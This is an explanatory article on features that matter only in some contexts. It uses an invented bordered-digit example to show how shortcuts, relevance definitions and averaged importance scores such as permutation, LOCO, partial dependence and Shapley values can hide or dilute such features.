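# Features that matter only in some contexts: how models come to rely on them and how importance scores can hide them

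## What it means for a feature to matter only sometimes

In machine learning, a feature is a part or property of the input that a model uses to compute its output: a group of pixels in a photograph, a word in a film review, a column in a table of loan applicants. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as a neural network that labels a photograph "cow" or "camel". Developers train a classifier on examples paired with the right answer (the label), and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. There can be millions of these numbers, and reading them seldom shows which features the model depends on. Researchers have therefore devised scores to measure this dependence, some for single predictions and some for whole datasets.

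An attribution gives each feature of an input a score meant to express how much that feature contributed to the model's prediction for that input. If a bank's model turns down an applicant, an attribution might assign a high score to her income and a low one to her age. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of such methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that they all rest on assumptions. For instance, a feature treated as "absent" has to be replaced with something, and the scores depend on the replacement.

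Global importance gives each feature one score for a whole dataset, usually an average. For a bank, it might rank income above age across all applicants. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) note that such an overview can obscure what a model does with a single case. They find a related fault in attribution methods that simulate a feature's absence by drawing values for it from the entire dataset. The score for one patient may then reflect the feature's effect on patients in general, which is misleading if she belongs to a subgroup that responds differently.

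A conditional feature affects the output, or carries information about the label, only when other features take certain values. The variable whose value determines whether the feature matters is called the context variable. A conditional feature can have a small score overall and still decide the outcome for a few inputs, because an average over many zeros and a few large numbers is small. This involves no contradiction. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, remark that the reverse would be confusing, as when a loan model treats age as crucial overall but irrelevant for each individual borrower.

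MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, provides a mild example. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) scored the importance of groups of pixels separately for each digit. Two groups scored very high for images of 0 but were not in the top five for any other digit, probably because those pixels have low values in a 0 and higher average values in the other digits.

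Every conditional feature involves an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature on the output depends on the value of another. But not every interaction makes a feature conditional, because a conditional feature must have no effect in some contexts. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the textbook example of an interaction, with two independent coin flips and a label that is 1 when exactly one coin shows heads. Either coin alone is useless for guessing the label, but the two together determine it. Neither coin is a conditional feature in the sense used here, because turning one over always changes the label, although the direction of the change depends on the other coin.

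### The bordered digits

In an invented example, each image shows a handwritten digit in the centre with a border around it. The digit, D, is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9. The border, B, is equally likely to be dark (B = 0) or bright (B = 1), whatever the digit. The label is the digit's parity, odd or even, except that it flips when the border is bright and the digit is a 3 or an 8.

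| Central digit | Label with a dark border | Label with a bright border | Effect of brightening the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | odd | odd | none |
| 3 | odd | even | flips the label |
| 8 | even | odd | flips the label |

As with the 1, repainting the border of the other seven digits changes nothing. But nobody can label a 3 or an 8 without looking at the border. So B is the conditional feature, and D is the context variable.

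A bright border changes the label of a 3 to even and the label of an 8 to odd. Because the two digits are equally common, these effects cancel, so someone who saw only the border would guess the label no better than chance. The border counts as one feature, although it consists of many pixels. These pixels all have the same brightness, so each is redundant once the rest are visible, and a score computed pixel by pixel could make the whole border look dispensable.

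A network trained on these images has to recognise the digit D from the central pixels, rather than receiving it as a number in a column, and combine it with the brightness at the edge. Experiments are needed to find out whether networks do this in practice. A network that learned parity and ignored the border would still be right on nine images in ten.

### Three questions in one word

"Is the border important?" has no single answer, because "important" can mean several things. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) asks what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. It distinguishes statistical, predictive, functional and causal senses, gives conditions under which they coincide and counterexamples where they differ, and concludes that researchers should benchmark two methods against each other only if they know that both target the same sense. For conditional features,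 it helps to separate three questions: whether the feature carries information about the label, whether this trained model uses it, and whether the model should use it.

Whether a feature carries information is a question about the data, and it can be asked in two ways. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. She may want to know which of them are individually associated with a disease, or whether a given biomarker adds information once she has all the others. She can't answer both questions with a single score. The border carries no information on its own but does once the digit is known.

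A feature that is informative only in some contexts may have no causal link to the outcome. Harel and colleagues describe a population in which smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew gum, while doctors recommend gum for earache. Earache has nothing to do with cancer, yet it helps predict cancer in a dataset that records gum and earache but not smoking, because gum chewers without earache are more likely to be smokers. A naïve researcher could conclude that earaches protect against cancer.

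Whether a particular model uses a feature is a separate question from whether the feature is related to the label in the data. A model may have missed an association, so, as Ewald and colleagues point out, an importance of zero does not show that the feature and label are unrelated. For example, the network that ignores the border correctly gets a border importance of zero, even though the border is related to the label. Conversely, a score can assign importance to a feature that the model never receives.

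*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that Shapley values can give credit to a feature the model does not contain. Its example is a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Shapley values score a feature by its average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be revealed. The version that conditions on the known features as they occur in the data gave credit to body mass index, which is not in the model but correlates with features that are. The version that breaks those correlations gave body mass index no credit.

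The better version depended on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, Chen and colleagues set hypothetical applicants' highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from the version that breaks correlations, because the other version gave high ranks to features the model barely used. For a simulated drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, the version that respects correlations recovered more of the true genes. All of these models were linear, so each feature had the same coefficient for every input, and the results concern correlation, not context. But they show that even for linear models, measuring what the model uses can require a different calculation from measuring what the data contain. The importance of a conditional feature also depends on which inputs one is asking about.

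How important a feature is in the data and how important it is to a model remain separate questions even when the model is perfect, such as one that labels every bordered digit correctly. Harel and colleagues prove that if a feature's importance in the data must equal its importance in every model that predicts the data without error, and the properties that define Shapley values must also hold, then every set of features must have value zero. The conflict arises because features can duplicate each other. A perfect model can use height in centimetres and ignore height in inches, although the two are equally informative.

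We cannot tell from the data or the model whether the model should use a feature. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined why researchers objected to certain correlations in 287 papers. In 126 papers, the objection was that the correlation would not hold on new data; in 104, that it was irrelevant to the task; in 80, that it involved social or ethical harm; and in 53, that a human would not use it (a paper could count more than once). Only 12 used the statistical definition, under which a correlation is spurious when it is not causal. These objections can conflict. For example, a physician might welcome a diagnostic cue that no human had noticed, provided it held up in other hospitals.

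### Shortcuts

Shortcuts are the best-known case of a model using a feature it should not. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably outside it, and that the model uses. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang) uses "spurious correlation" for the association in the data, and calls a spurious attribute a shortcut feature only once a model relies on it.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned location. It could instead have learned shape or the number of white pixels, since the moons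 were smaller. All three rules fit the training images, and no test on similar images can distinguish them.

This also happens outside toy problems. In a study of pneumonia detection that Geirhos and colleagues discuss, a classifier learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token that technicians place on the patient, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

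*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes a 2019 experiment in which training images of handwritten digits contained one extra pixel whose position revealed the class. Without that pixel at test time, accuracy dropped from 100% to 13%. Guessing would give about 10%. Anyone who removed the pixel would notice the drop at once because it was a shortcut for every digit, whereas the border in the invented example affects only two of the ten.

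### Why a conditional feature can pass for a shortcut

In the bordered digits, the border is part of the rule that produces the labels, so a network that no longer relied on it would get every bright-bordered 3 and 8 wrong. An auditor would probably still be suspicious of a network that used the border, because it lies at the edge, away from the object, and affects the network's answers for only a few digits, in opposite directions for the 3 and the 8. Bell and Wang observe that research on image recognition commonly assumes that foregrounds are relevant and backgrounds are not, but that assumption would be wrong for these images.

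Many features of language matter only in some contexts. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare a director's name in a film review with the word "not". Replacing "Spielberg" with another name doesn't change the review's sentiment, so a model should ignore the name. Removing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, though "not" by itself doesn't make a review negative. They call a feature necessary if changing it would probably change the label, and sufficient for a label if adding it to an example with a different label would probably change that example's label to match. Researchers have counted both the name and the negation as spurious because neither is sufficient. But the negation is necessary, so even an ideal reader has to use it.

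The border of a 3 is necessary in this sense. But averaged over all images with a bright border and an even label, its necessity is only one in five, because four of the five digits in that group would keep their even label if the border were dark. So the distinction that Joshi and colleagues draw works well for the border in its context, but an average can make the border look more like the director's name. They define both quantities for individual examples before averaging, which is the right order for this purpose.

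Confusing necessary features with irrelevant ones causes practical problems. Erasing a feature from a model's internal representation is effective for irrelevant features, but when Joshi and colleagues erased a necessary one, performance suffered significantly. Necessary features are also harder to test. A tester can change an irrelevant feature and check that the prediction stays the same. Changing a necessary feature should change the prediction, so the tester must instead hold it fixed and vary its context, which introduces new difficulties. For example, the language model RoBERTa-large was tested on two sets of sentence pairs that share most of their words although one sentence does not follow from the other. It was right 93.6% of the time on one set and 56.2% on the other, but the second set also required grammatical knowledge that the first rarely needed, so the gap does not measure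 reliance on shared words alone.

The same border could also be an artifact of how the images were collected. Photographs of skin lesions often have dark corners. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) explains that these come from the round lens the examiner presses against the skin, not from the disease. If a clinic that used such a lens happened to send in more melanomas, a classifier could learn to count dark corners as evidence of cancer. If it did so only when the lesion's appearance left the diagnosis open, the dark corners would be both a shortcut and a conditional feature.

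Even the bordered digits could have arisen this way. Suppose the true task is plain parity, half the digits were on bright paper, and a clerk mislabelled the 3s and 8s in that half. The images and labels would be the same as before, and so would a network trained on them and any attribution computed from it, but the network would have learned the clerk's mistake rather than the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues use an example with stars and moons to make the same point, that a network cannot infer the intended solution from the training data. Even an accurate importance score cannot identify that solution, because it describes the data or the model and doesn't show where the labels came from.

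Evidence about conditional features comes from several kinds of research. Formal definitions and exact calculation establish what a given score must be when the rule is fully known. Training experiments on artificial data show when networks learn a rule in which a feature matters only sometimes, but not how common such rules are outside the experiment. Tests of attribution methods can show whether an explanation finds the deciding feature if the experimenter has planted it. Studies of models trained on natural images show which features models rely on under realistic conditions, although the true rule is usually unknown. For example, *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* found that border pixels alone were enough to train and test classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Trials of methods that report importance by context can establish whether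 a method can identify the context without someone specifying it in advance.

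## Formal definitions of context-dependent relevance

Most formal definitions of relevance use mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty about Y is measured by its entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible value of Y. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss with a known result has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between X and Y is I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y | X) is the average entropy of Y that remains once X is known. Mutual information is zero exactly when X and Y are independent.

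Half of the bordered digits have an odd label, so the label Y has 1 bit of entropy. The border B alone gives no information about Y, so I(Y; B) = 0. The digit D determines the label for eight of the ten digits, but for the 3 and the 8 both labels remain equally likely. An average of 0.2 bits of entropy therefore remains once D is known, so I(Y; D) = 0.8 bits.

Conditional mutual information applies the same calculation to only the cases where another variable has a given value. Among the 3s, the border determines the label, so I(Y; B | D = 3) = 1 bit. Among the 1s, it gives no information about the label, so I(Y; B | D = 1) = 0. When no value of D is given, the expression means the average over all digits, I(Y; B | D) = (8 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 0.2 bits. This equals the uncertainty about the label that remains once the digit is known. A border that gave a little information about the label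 for every digit could also average 0.2 bits, so the average does not show that the border matters for only two digits.

Under the standard definitions, a feature X is marginally relevant if I(Y; X) > 0. It is relevant if I(Y; X | S) > 0 for some set S of other features, possibly empty, and irrelevant otherwise. The border is therefore relevant but not marginally relevant, so screening features one at a time would discard it.

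In 1994, John, Kohavi and Pfleger distinguished between strong and weak relevance. A strongly relevant feature adds information even when all the others are known, while a weakly relevant one adds information only when some of the others are missing. The border as a whole is strongly relevant, but each of its redundant pixels is only weakly relevant.

### Comparing one context with all of them

None of these definitions identifies the contexts in which a feature matters. Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2016), in *Context-dependent feature analysis with random forests*, therefore single out one variable C as the context. They call X context-dependent if there are some set S of other inputs, some values s for that set and some context value c such that

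I(Y; X | S = s, C = c) ≠ I(Y; X | S = s).

So X must carry a different amount of information in context c than when the context is unknown, for at least some values of the other inputs. If the two sides are equal for every choice of S, s and c, X is context-independent. If the digit is the context and the border is the only other input, S is empty. The left-hand side is then 1 bit for a 3 or an 8 and the right-hand side is 0, so the border is context-dependent.

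A context-dependent feature is context-complementary in context c if knowing the context never lowers the information it carries, whatever the other inputs are. It is context-redundant if knowing the context never raises that information. The border is complementary in contexts 3 and 8. An exact copy of the context variable is redundant because it carries no further information once the context is known.

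Context dependence in this sense covers more than conditional features. When the label is 1 if exactly one of two coins shows heads, neither coin is a conditional feature, but each carries 0 bits on its own and 1 bit once the other is known, so each is context-dependent with respect to the other. The digit is also context-dependent with respect to the border, because it carries 0.8 bits when the border is unknown and 1 bit when it is known, whether dark or bright. A definition that compared one context value with another would exclude both cases, since each coin is equally informative whether the other shows heads or tails, and the digit is equally informative under dark and bright borders. Sutera and colleagues mention that definition, among others, as too narrow.

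They also give an example in which averaging over a second input hides the dependence. Two inputs, X1 and X2, and the context C are independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1. If X2 equals C, the label is a copy of X1. If X2 differs from C, the label is 2 or 3 at random, regardless of X1. X1 then carries the following information about the label, in bits:

| | Context unknown | C = 0 | C = 1 |
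|---|---|---|---|
| X2 = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| X2 = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Average over X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The context makes no difference in the bottom row, but in each of the other rows it determines whether X1 determines the label or is useless. X1 is neither complementary nor redundant, because it becomes more informative in one of those rows and less informative in the other. This is why the definition requires particular values s instead of an average over S.

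### A forest score for context dependence

Sutera and colleagues adapt a random-forest importance score to find context-dependent features. A decision tree sorts examples by splitting them on one feature at a time, and a random forest combines many such trees. The usual method scores a feature X by computing, at each node that splits on X, the mutual information between X and the label among the examples that reach that node. It weights each value by the fraction of all examples that reach the node, sums the weighted values over each tree, and averages the sums over the forest.

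If the trees pick their features entirely at random, grow to full depth and have unlimited data, this score becomes a weighted average of I(Y; X | S) over all sets S of other inputs. For the bordered digits, the border scores 0.1 bits, because half the trees split on the border first, which gains no information, and the other half split on the digit first, after which splitting on the border gains 0.2 bits. The digit scores the remaining 0.9 bits.

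Growing one forest for each context and another on all the data, then comparing a feature's scores, can fail to reveal context dependence. In the example with X1 and X2, X1 scores 0.5 in every forest, even with unlimited data. When the number of trees is limited, scores may also differ for reasons unrelated to the context, because the forests will by chance have used different combinations of the other inputs.

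The new score needs only one forest, grown without the context variable. At each node that splits on X, it compares the information calculated from all the examples there with the information calculated from only those with C = c. It adds up the absolute differences, with the same weights as before. For X1, the trees that split on X1 first contribute nothing. In the others, the two nodes that split on X1 have differences of |0.5 − 1| and |0.5 − 0|, which can't cancel because both are positive. The score for X1 is therefore 0.25. The border doesn't need this refinement because it is the only input besides the context. It scores 1 for the contexts 3 and 8, and 0 for the other eight digits.

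Sutera and colleagues prove that a feature is context-independent if and only if this score is zero for every value of the context. The theorem assumes infinitely many fully grown, totally randomised trees, exact knowledge of the mutual informations, and discrete inputs and context. It doesn't cover ordinary random forests, which use the best available split at each node. With finitely many trees and unlimited data, a positive score still proves context dependence, but a zero may only mean that no tree tested the right combination.

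With limited data, a positive score is not enough to show that a feature is context-dependent, because estimates of mutual information are rarely exactly zero even for unrelated variables. Sutera and colleagues therefore shuffle the context variable 1,000 times and count how often the shuffled data give a higher score than the real data. The analyst must also choose the context variable, a step that methods that search for regions are meant to avoid. A related theorem rules out some candidates by showing that no feature is context-dependent with respect to a variable that is irrelevant to the label.

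### Results on artificial and medical data

Two of the paper's four tests use artificial problems and calculate the scores exactly. In one, the label is 2 whenever X1 is 0. Otherwise it equals X2 in one context and X3 in the other. The ordinary score for X2 is 0.125, while its score is 0.5 in the context where the label can depend on it and 0 in the other. The ordinary score is lower than 0.25, the mean of the two context scores, because without the context variable the influence of X2 is mixed with what looks like noise. The new score correctly marks X2 and X3 as context-dependent and X1 as context-independent.

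The other artificial problem uses a seven-segment display like a digital clock's, and the task is to name the digit from the lit segments. All seven segments work as usual in the first context, but three are irrelevant in the second. Those three come out as context-dependent, but so do the other four, even though they behave the same way in both contexts. This is because the four carry more information when the three are irrelevant. The importance of one of the four, for example, rises from 0.41 to 0.62. So a positive score shows that a feature's usefulness changes with the context, but a different feature may cause the change.

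Sutera and colleagues then used clinical variables from 132 cancer patients to predict which of 22 sites the primary tumour was in, with the patient's sex as the context. Four variables gave significant results. The importance of the tumour's tissue type, for example, was 0.35 overall, 0.14 in women and 0.40 in men. With 32 tests at the 5% level, one or two false positives would be expected. But for three of the four variables, none of the 1,000 shuffles gave a score above the real one, so those three results are unlikely to be due to multiple testing. They acknowledge that the biological meaning of the findings still had to be verified.

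The results on brain cancer are weaker. Data on 32 genes in 113 tissue samples of two tumour subtypes were used to look for pairs of genes whose relationship differed by subtype. The new score found 49 such relationships for one subtype and 26 for the other, while comparing separate forests found 3 and 4. The paper attributes the difference to the new score's greater sensitivity. But each subtype involved 992 tests at the 5% level, of which about 50 would be significant by chance, and the paper mentions no correction for this. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the additional relationships are real, which leaves the theorem and the artificial problems as the evidence for the new score.

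### Older definitions of context

Turney (1996), in *The Identification of Context-Sensitive Features*, calls a feature primary if it is informative on its own and contextual if it is informative only in combination with others. In spoken vowel classification, the sound spectrum is primary, the speaker's accent is contextual, and the speaker's hair colour is irrelevant.

By these definitions, the digit is primary and the border is contextual. Turney calls a primary feature strongly context-sensitive to a contextual one if each improves predictions when the other is known. So he would say that the digit is sensitive to the border, because the digit's meaning depends on it. The same rule can also be described naturally by saying that the border matters only for certain digits.

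However, Turney's classification depends on whether a feature's effects happen to cancel. Suppose a bright border flipped the label of the 3 but not the 8. The border alone would then carry about 0.007 bits of information about the label, because bright borders would go with slightly fewer odd labels. The border would become primary, and the digit would no longer be strongly context-sensitive to it, even though the rule for the 3 had not changed. Sutera and colleagues object that these requirements about what a feature reveals on its own seem unnatural, and the altered example supports their objection. Turney notes that he offers no theorems or experiments, and that checking every subset of features is infeasible in general.

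*Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 1996) studies the contexts in which a variable does not matter. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows between variables and a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. The arrows can express only independences that hold for all values of the other variables. In the bordered digits, an arrow would have to run from the border to the label, even though the border is irrelevant for eight of the digits.

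Context-specific independence means that two variables X and Y are independent in a context c, so that P(X | Y, c) = P(X | c) for every value of Y that can occur there. The full definition also allows for further known variables. The label is independent of the border in contexts 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, so the arrow between them can be deleted in each of these. A feature is conditional in the data if it is independent of the label in some contexts but not in others. The definition of Sutera and colleagues picks out contexts 3 and 8 instead, because they are the only ones where the border carries more information about the label than the 0 bits it carries overall.

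Boutilier and colleagues made tables smaller and calculations faster by storing the tables as trees. A full table for the bordered digits has 20 rows. A tree that splits on the digit first needs only 12 end points, one for each of the eight ordinary digits and two each for the 3 and the 8. This tree shows that the border is irrelevant to a 1, because the border never appears on that branch. But a tree that splits on the border first has 20 end points, and the border appears on every branch, so the tree's shape no longer shows the independence. Boutilier and colleagues point out that the order of the splits can hide an independence that is present in the numbers.

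Context-specific independence is even harder to verify in larger networks. According to *Context-Specific Likelihood Weighting* (2021), verifying an ordinary conditional independence takes time proportional to the size of the diagram, but verifying an arbitrary context-specific one is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Senses in which the border is null

In their work on null importance, Raskutti and colleagues define a separate condition for each sense of "irrelevant." The table applies these conditions to the border and the rule that produces the labels.

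| Sense | A feature is null if | The border |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | it carries no information about the label on its own | null |
| Conditional | it carries no information once all other features are known | not null (0.2 bits) |
| Global functional | changing it never changes the output | not null |
| Local functional | changing it does not change the output near one particular input | null for eight digits, not null for a 3 or an 8 |
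| Risk-based | the best model without it predicts as well as the best model with it | not null, if the models can express the rule |
| Causal | setting it to different values leaves the distribution of the label unchanged | null |

The local version concerns small changes to continuous features. Since the border has only two values, the nearest equivalent is to repaint it.

The border is causally null because the causal definition compares the labels of the whole population, and half of those labels are odd whether all the borders are dark or all are bright. Repainting the border still changes the label of every 3 and every 8. In a list accompanying their simulations, Raskutti and colleagues class features like the two coins as causally relevant, but that would require a definition that holds the other features fixed, which theirs does not.

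Risk-based importance depends on which models are allowed and how error is measured. Suppose a model may only add a number for the digit to a number for the border. Under squared error, the border is null because the best such model sets both border numbers to zero. If the measure is accuracy instead, the same kind of model can use the border on the same data to get every 3 right without getting any more 8s wrong, which raises accuracy from 90% to 95%.

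Raskutti and colleagues prove that the risk-based and conditional senses coincide if the permitted models include the true probabilities and the average error is lowest only when a model predicts those probabilities. Even then, an estimate can miss features that the definition counts as relevant. In one of their simulations, six of 18 features determined the outcome in pairs, as the two coins do. They measured how much worse a model predicted when refitted without a given feature. In principle, this should have revealed all six, but with 500 examples it did not, because the fitted models did not capture the interactions accurately enough.

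The choice of sense can have legal and social consequences. Raskutti and colleagues point out that demographic parity, a fairness criterion that requires decisions to be independent of a protected attribute such as sex, is the same condition as marginal nullity. A lender could satisfy it with a model that favoured men in one group of applicants and women in another, as long as the differences cancelled overall. That model would violate individual fairness, which requires similar decisions for similar people and corresponds to the local functional sense.

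### Applying the definitions to a trained network

Apart from the functional senses, these definitions describe the data, but one can apply them to a network by replacing the label Y with the network's answer Ŷ. For a network that ignores the border, I(Ŷ; B | D = 3) is 0, although I(Y; B | D = 3) is 1 bit. If a network's answers for the digit 1 varied with the border, I(Ŷ; B | D = 1) would be positive, although I(Y; B | D = 1) is 0. Comparing these values can show in which contexts a network underuses or overuses a feature, but not that it uses the feature correctly. For example, if a network classified every dark-bordered 3 as even and every bright-bordered 3 as odd, I(Ŷ; B | D = 3) would also be 1 bit, but the network would be wrong about every 3.

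The comparison works here because the border is independent of the digit. When features duplicate each other, the information in a network's answers no longer shows which of them it uses. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a function that averages two identical inputs. Each input is conditionally null because the other supplies the same information, yet changing either alone changes the output. Similarly, a network might use a single border pixel even though that pixel carries no information once the rest of the border is known. Detecting this dependence would require repainting that pixel alone, which produces an image unlike any in the data.

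The formulas condition on the true digit D, but the network's use of the border depends on which digit it recognises. If it mistakes a badly written 3 for a 5, it will ignore the border on that image, even if it has learned the rule perfectly. Such errors would lower the measured value of I(Ŷ; B | D = 3) below 1 bit. The formulas also cannot predict whether a network will learn the rule, since they contain nothing about its architecture, the number of training images or the training procedure.

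## What averages over a dataset or a class conceal

Developers who want to know which features a trained model depends on usually compute a global importance score. The four common measures all average over a dataset. For the bordered digits, we can calculate each measure by hand for an exact model, one that labels every image correctly. The model's output f is the probability it assigns to the label being odd, which is always 1 or 0.

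### Four measures applied to the border

Permutation importance is the accuracy a model loses when someone shuffles a feature's values among the inputs. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, write it as

PI_j = E[L(Y, f(X̃_j, X_−j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

E is the average over inputs, X̃_j is a value of feature j drawn at random from the dataset, and X_−j is all the other features. The loss L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Shuffling the borders gives half the images a border of the other brightness. This changes the model's answer only for 3s and 8s, which make up a fifth of the images, so the border scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Shuffling the digits makes the model wrong half the time, so the digit scores 0.50.

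Instead of shuffling a feature, one can leave it out and retrain. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defines this measure, known as LOCO (leave one covariate out), as

LOCO_j = E[L(Y, f_−j(X_−j)) − L(Y, f(X))],

where f_−j is a model trained without feature j. Without the border, the best possible model still gets eight digits right and has to guess on the 3s and 8s, so the border again scores 0.10. If L is squared error, the retrained model does best by answering 0.5 for a 3 or an 8, and the border scores 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

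Partial dependence gives a curve instead of a single number. It is the model's average output when one feature is set to the same value x for every input:

PD_j(x) = E[f(x, X_−j)].

The curve for the border is flat because the model's average output is 0.5 whether every border is dark or every border is bright. With dark borders, the model calls five of the ten digits odd. With bright borders, it switches the 3 to even and the 8 to odd, so it still calls five digits odd.

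The Shapley value of feature j for an input x is

φ_j(x) = Σ_S w(S) [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], with v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_−S)].

Here v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the rest take values from the dataset. The weight w(S) is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With only two features, the formula for the border reduces to

φ_B = ½ [v(B) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(B, D) − v(D)].

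On a dark-bordered 3, revealing the border first leaves the average output at 0.5, so the first bracket is zero. Revealing it after the digit raises the output from 0.5 to 1, so φ_B = 0.25. The border gets 0.25 or −0.25 on every 3 and 8, and zero on all other digits.

Analysts usually turn these local values into a global score by averaging their absolute values, I_j = (1/n) Σ |φ_j(x_i)|, as *φ-Table* (2025) does. The border's score is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the digit's is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45.

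| Measure | Border, all images | Border, 3s and 8s | Border, other digits | Digit, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| LOCO (error rate) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Partial dependence (change from dark to bright) | 0 | −1 for a 3, +1 for an 8 | 0 | not applicable |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.45 |

The two permutation scores add up to 0.60, although the model is only 0.50 more accurate than guessing. Casalicchio and colleagues explain that permutation importance credits an interaction in full to every feature involved, while a Shapley value divides it among them. This is why the border's Shapley score is half its permutation score.

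### Grouping the images by label

Computing the score separately for each class doesn't reveal what the overall score hides about the bordered digits. The odd class consists of 1s, 5s, 7s and 9s with either border, 3s with a dark border and 8s with a bright one. The border matters only for the 3s and 8s, which are a fifth of these images, so its permutation importance within the class is 0.10. The score is also 0.10 in the even class, where the bright-bordered 3s and dark-bordered 8s again make up a fifth of the images.

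Class averages fail here because the context variable is the digit, and the label does not determine whether the digit is a 3 or an 8. They would work if there were ten classes, one for each digit, and a bright border swapped the labels of the 3 and the 8. The class "3" would contain dark-bordered 3s and bright-bordered 8s, and all of their labels would depend on the border. The border's permutation importance would be 0.5 in classes 3 and 8 and zero in the other eight. Grouping by label works if each class lies entirely inside or entirely outside the context. Because a class can contain examples of both kinds, some researchers cluster heatmaps within a class instead of averaging them.

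Grouping images by both label and digit creates another problem. All 3s labelled odd have dark borders, so shuffling borders among them changes nothing, and the border scores zero on images where it decides the answer. The replacement borders have to come from the whole dataset. Casalicchio and colleagues calculate a local importance for each input by averaging the change in loss over all replacement values in the dataset. The global score is the mean of these local scores, so an analyst can average them over any group without shuffling again.

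Restricting the data before calculating importance scores can give very different results. In a test on Boston house prices, the most important feature had a score of 32.0. When the scores were recalculated using only the districts where this feature was below 10, its score fell to 10.4 and another feature ranked first. Leaving out observations changes the distribution of the features, so a lower score in a subgroup may partly reflect the narrower range of replacement values.

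### Dilution

A global permutation score is the sum of the scores in each context, weighted by how common the contexts are:

PI_j = Σ_c P(c) PI_j(c).

For the border, the permutation score is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.10. If 3s and 8s made up only 1% of the images, the permutation score would fall to 0.005 and the mean absolute Shapley value to 0.0025, even though the border would still determine the label of every 3 and 8. As with mutual information, a feature that made a small difference for every digit could have the same score.

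Casalicchio and colleagues demonstrated dilution with a random forest trained on 10,000 simulated examples. The outcome was X1 + X2 plus some noise, with an additional 10 × X1 when X3 was 0 and 10 × X2 when X3 was 1. Across the whole dataset, X1 and X2 had almost equal permutation importance, measured as the increase in mean squared error, with a score of about 77 for X2. When X3 was 0, X1 scored 152 and X2 scored 1.4, and when X3 was 1 the scores were reversed. A model that matched the formula exactly would score 242 and 2, so these figures describe what the forest learned, not the formula. Neither feature is conditional in the strict sense, because each still has a small effect in its weaker context.

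The same effect appears in medical data. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) modelled the risk of death for 14,407 people using 79 features. It compared a bar chart of mean absolute Shapley values with a plot that has one dot per person. The bar chart combines the size of an effect with the number of people it affects. The dot plot showed that some test results with low global importance mattered a lot for a few people, always by raising their predicted risk. A blood pressure of 180 also raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones, which a single score for blood pressure could not show.

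Mean absolute values are still used, though often alongside other summaries. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that rate answers from language models, also reports the harmonic mean of each feature's rank on individual inputs. This reduces dilution because high ranks on a few inputs count for more. For example, a feature that ranked first on 1% of inputs and 100th on the rest would have an ordinary mean rank of 99 but a harmonic mean rank of about 50. That would still place it below a feature that ranked 20th on every input.

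### Cancellation

The partial dependence curve is flat for a different reason. A bright border changes the probability of "odd" by −1 for a 3 and by +1 for an 8, and these changes cancel in the average. The curve would stay flat if 3s and 8s were more common, as long as they were equally common. Even if the dataset contained only 3s and 8s, in equal numbers, the curve would be flat at 0.5.

One remedy is to draw a separate line for each image, showing how its prediction changes with the feature. For the border, most lines would be flat, those for 3s would fall from 1 to 0, and those for 8s would rise from 0 to 1. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, instead divide the inputs into regions where these lines are more alike.

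Mean absolute Shapley values avoid this cancellation because they drop the sign before averaging. *φ-Table* points out that a feature can therefore have a high score without pushing predictions in any consistent direction. But effects can also cancel within a single Shapley value, before its absolute value is taken. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) considers a model with the output x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2. If the features are independent and average zero, the Shapley value of x1 is x1 + x1·x2. When x2 = −1, this value is always zero, even though the output falls by one for each unit increase in x1. The paper suggests taking the absolute value of each part before adding them.

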